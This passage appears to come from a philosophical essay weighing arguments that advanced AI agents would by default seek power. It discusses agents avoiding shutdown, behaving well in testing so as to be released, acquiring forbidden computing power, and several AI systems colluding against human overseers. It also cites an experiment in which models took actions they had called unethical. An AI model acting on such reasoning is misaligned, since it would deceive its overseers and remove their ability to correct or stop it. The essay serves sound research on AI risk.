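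Defenders should probably choose the second horn and change the argument. An agent that wants to build bridges or cure diseases will regard all 9,000 kinds of sheep-counting as a single way of doing nothing, but it will care which outside state it reaches. For such an agent, Dreamland is no more attractive than shutdown, and both are usually worse than staying active. This explanation of why agents would avoid shutdown doesn't rely on the number of states in the model, but it does rely on the substantive assumption that the agent's goals concern the outside world, so defenders can no longer claim to know nothing about what the agent wants.

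Thorstad's remaining objection, the motivational inertness of involution, is about goals. An involution is a reshuffling that swaps outcomes in pairs. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, and in 18 of them the highest-valued act is a crime. But this doesn't mean that he has a 75 per cent chance of being a criminal, or that he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing made some assignments far more likely than others. He expects reasonably good training to do the same for a system that can learn values.

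The objection is strong for choices like this one, because nearly everyone who raises a child or trains an AI system teaches it not to rob people. The best reply is to look at choices that training didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar's argument applies there, since many goals fit the agent's training equally well but would lead it to respond differently to an unfamiliar off switch. Thorstad can answer that a superintelligent agent would work out from what it had learned that disempowering humanity is wrong. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, understanding this wouldn't be enough to make the agent care.

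In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) grants that defenders could argue that a superintelligence would understand the moral reasons against disempowering people without being moved by them. He objects that the theorems assume this without argument. Some models in Anthropic's experiment acknowledged that an action was unethical and then took it. This is some evidence that a system can understand moral reasons without being moved by them, though the situations were far less extreme than the ones Thorstad has in mind.

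Thorstad also describes a "wise fool" problem in his 2024 paper. The theorems concern agents clever enough to overcome humanity, but model them with reinforcement learning tools that psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. This objection seems less serious than his others. Tarsney gets similar results without reinforcement learning, assuming only that the agent maximises expected utility. Thorstad himself says that a system trained by simple rewards may develop a rich internal structure, and a reward function can summarise such a system's preferences without describing how it thinks.

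### More likely than the alternatives

Gallow warns that even if convergence makes a dangerous act more likely than each of its alternatives, the act may still be unlikely. He compares this to people picking a number up to a billion. If they were a thousand times as likely to pick 500,000,000 as any other number, they would still pick it only about once in a million tries. Similarly, an agent might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to do either.

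This is correct about particular acts, but many different acts could cause a catastrophe. Suppose we pick a number from one to a billion, and each multiple of 100,000 is 100,000 times as likely as each of the other numbers. Any given multiple will come up only about once in 20,000 tries, but about half of all picks will be multiples of 100,000. Similarly, if many different plans would disempower humanity along the way, disempowerment could be likely even though each plan is unlikely. We therefore need to know how many of the plans open to an agent would harm people, which depends on the agent's environment.

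Gallow doubts that we can infer this from the tendencies he found. He observes that other agents tend to force more decisions, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices. Agents who like to have more choices later may therefore have a reason not to remove humans, even though humans might switch them off. An agent that wants to keep its goals has some reason to fear people who might change them, but those people may also help it achieve those goals. He concludes that the tendencies "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion.

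### Which decisions would an agent face?

Gallow has a natural way to spread probabilities over goals but not over decisions. A decision is an arrangement of acts, risks, delays and later choices, sometimes involving other agents, and we can't make a neutral mixture of decisions by shuffling labels.

The lack of such a mixture matters more for the environmental question than any dispute about goals. On the junction map, 75 per cent of travellers went to the junction when the road was free, 50 per cent when the toll was 0.25, and 25 per cent when they had already chosen among nine places. Suppose each traveller faces one of these three situations. If nine in ten find a free road and the rest are split equally between the other two situations, 71 per cent will choose the junction. If nine in ten have already chosen a place, with the rest again split equally, 29 per cent will. The two cases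 differ only in the mixture of environments, since the goals come from the same distribution.

Someone who claims that most agents would seek power "in most situations" is relying on a distribution over decisions, whether or not they describe it. Until they do, we can't say whether the claim is true. This counts against Bostrom's claim about a "wide range of situations", but it also limits Gallow's conclusion that the convergence thesis is "mostly false". Gallow's reason is that, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. This shows that there are exceptions, but he can't show that they are common without a distribution over decisions.

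The decisions an AI system faces depend on which tasks people give it, how long they let it work, what they let it access and its own earlier choices, so they are not random. We can therefore learn something about the mixture by looking at how companies use these systems, though present uses may be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would be used.

Even a complete record of an agent's decisions wouldn't be enough, because some matter far more than others. An agent might behave harmlessly in a million ordinary decisions and seize power in the only one that gave it a realistic chance. It would be dangerous even though it doesn't seek power in most situations.

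### Why even odds would matter

Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would have power-seeking tendencies "would be more than enough to worry about". On his view, developers must be very confident before deployment that they have removed a default tendency, even if the tendency doesn't predict what will happen.

Suppose the agent has a one in two chance of having the tendency, developers have a one in five chance of failing to remove it, and the agent then has a one in ten chance of succeeding in a takeover. These made-up figures give a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. That is too low to make catastrophe the expected result of building the agent, but few people would accept a 1 per cent risk of permanently losing control of the future. Someone can therefore reject Bostrom's default claim and still think the danger is serious.

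Good behavior in testing may not give developers the confidence they need. Bostrom argued that behaving well during testing is a convergent means, because both friendly and unfriendly agents want to be released. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly. If friendly agents always pass a test and unfriendly ones pass it nine times in ten, a pass lowers the probability that the agent is unfriendly only from 50 to 47 per cent. A test is more informative if unfriendly agents are bad at pretending to be friendly or can't tell that they are being tested.

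Tarsney doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe. He thinks it's unclear whether bad tendencies will be difficult to remove, and he says the most interesting figure would be the chance that an agent seeks power when it has limited prospects of success and would lose a lot by failing. That chance depends on the losses and risks the agent would face, which nobody has worked out.

Defenders of the default claim can also reply that they need a strong tendency towards power-seeking only in the situations that advanced AI is likely to face, not in every decision. They have several reasons to expect those situations to favour power-seeking.

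A user can already give a language model an objective, and software around the model will carry out the plan it writes and revise it as results come in. Tarsney expects people to build more systems like this for commercial reasons, because they could replace a great deal of human labour. A system that runs part of a business also needs access to money, computers and other people's accounts, which gives it more ways to acquire power than a system that only answers questions.

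Carlsmith adds that some valuable tasks take a long time, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing someone's retirement savings. An agent with five years to work has time to benefit from stolen computing power, while an agent with ten minutes to write some code does not. Training might also produce long-term concerns by accident. For example, a system that learned to be harmless might try to reduce harm in the distant future.

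Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that plan over an unlimited future, and he expects many tasks to be too short for a large-scale grab for resources to help. People could also get much useful work from systems that don't plan ahead or don't understand their situation well enough to see how they could seize power.

He is less optimistic about how vulnerable the world will be. He thinks we are heading for a situation where humans will keep their power only if AI systems choose not to take it or active safeguards stop them. A single superintelligence might not be able to take over alone, because slightly weaker AI systems would monitor it and strengthen defences against it. But humans would then depend on those other systems, and several might cooperate against humans or independently stop obeying them.

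These scenarios need further assumptions. Systems that cooperate must be able to reach an agreement, and each may have to accept a smaller share of the gains. They must also have a reason to leave humans out of the deal. Systems that stop obeying independently must do so close enough together that people can't deal with one before the next. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to build agents of the dangerous kind, but he thinks it much less clear that seizing power will be rational for them.

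### What a careful default claim would specify

The word "default" has several meanings in these arguments. Omohundro's drives are present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his default includes designers who take ordinary precautions but don't work against these particular drives. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random unless someone plans them carefully. Carlsmith discusses default options and motives with a highly incautious developer in mind, one who isn't worried at all about AI systems seizing power. A prediction about that developer's system may be true but tell us little about a system whose developer tests for power-seeking and monitors what the system does.

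Anyone making a careful claim about default behaviour has to state what precautions they assume and where the agents' goals come from, such as a random draw or a particular kind of training. They have to describe the environment in enough detail to compare seizing power with the best alternative, including how long the agent has, what it can reach, who could stop it, how likely it is to succeed and what happens if it fails. They also have to state how much power the agent would seek and how likely this is, since "more than chance", "more often than not" and "often enough to worry about" are different thresholds.

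For example, someone might claim that at least one in ten agents asked to increase a company's profits over five years will acquire computing power that their operators have forbidden. The claim might cover only agents trained by current methods, with the usual safety training, under monitoring that would catch no more than one attempt in five. It could turn out to be false, and researchers could begin to test it with shorter projects and simulated companies. If the monitoring caught nine attempts in ten, or the agents had ten minutes instead of five years, this would be a different claim and would need new evidence.
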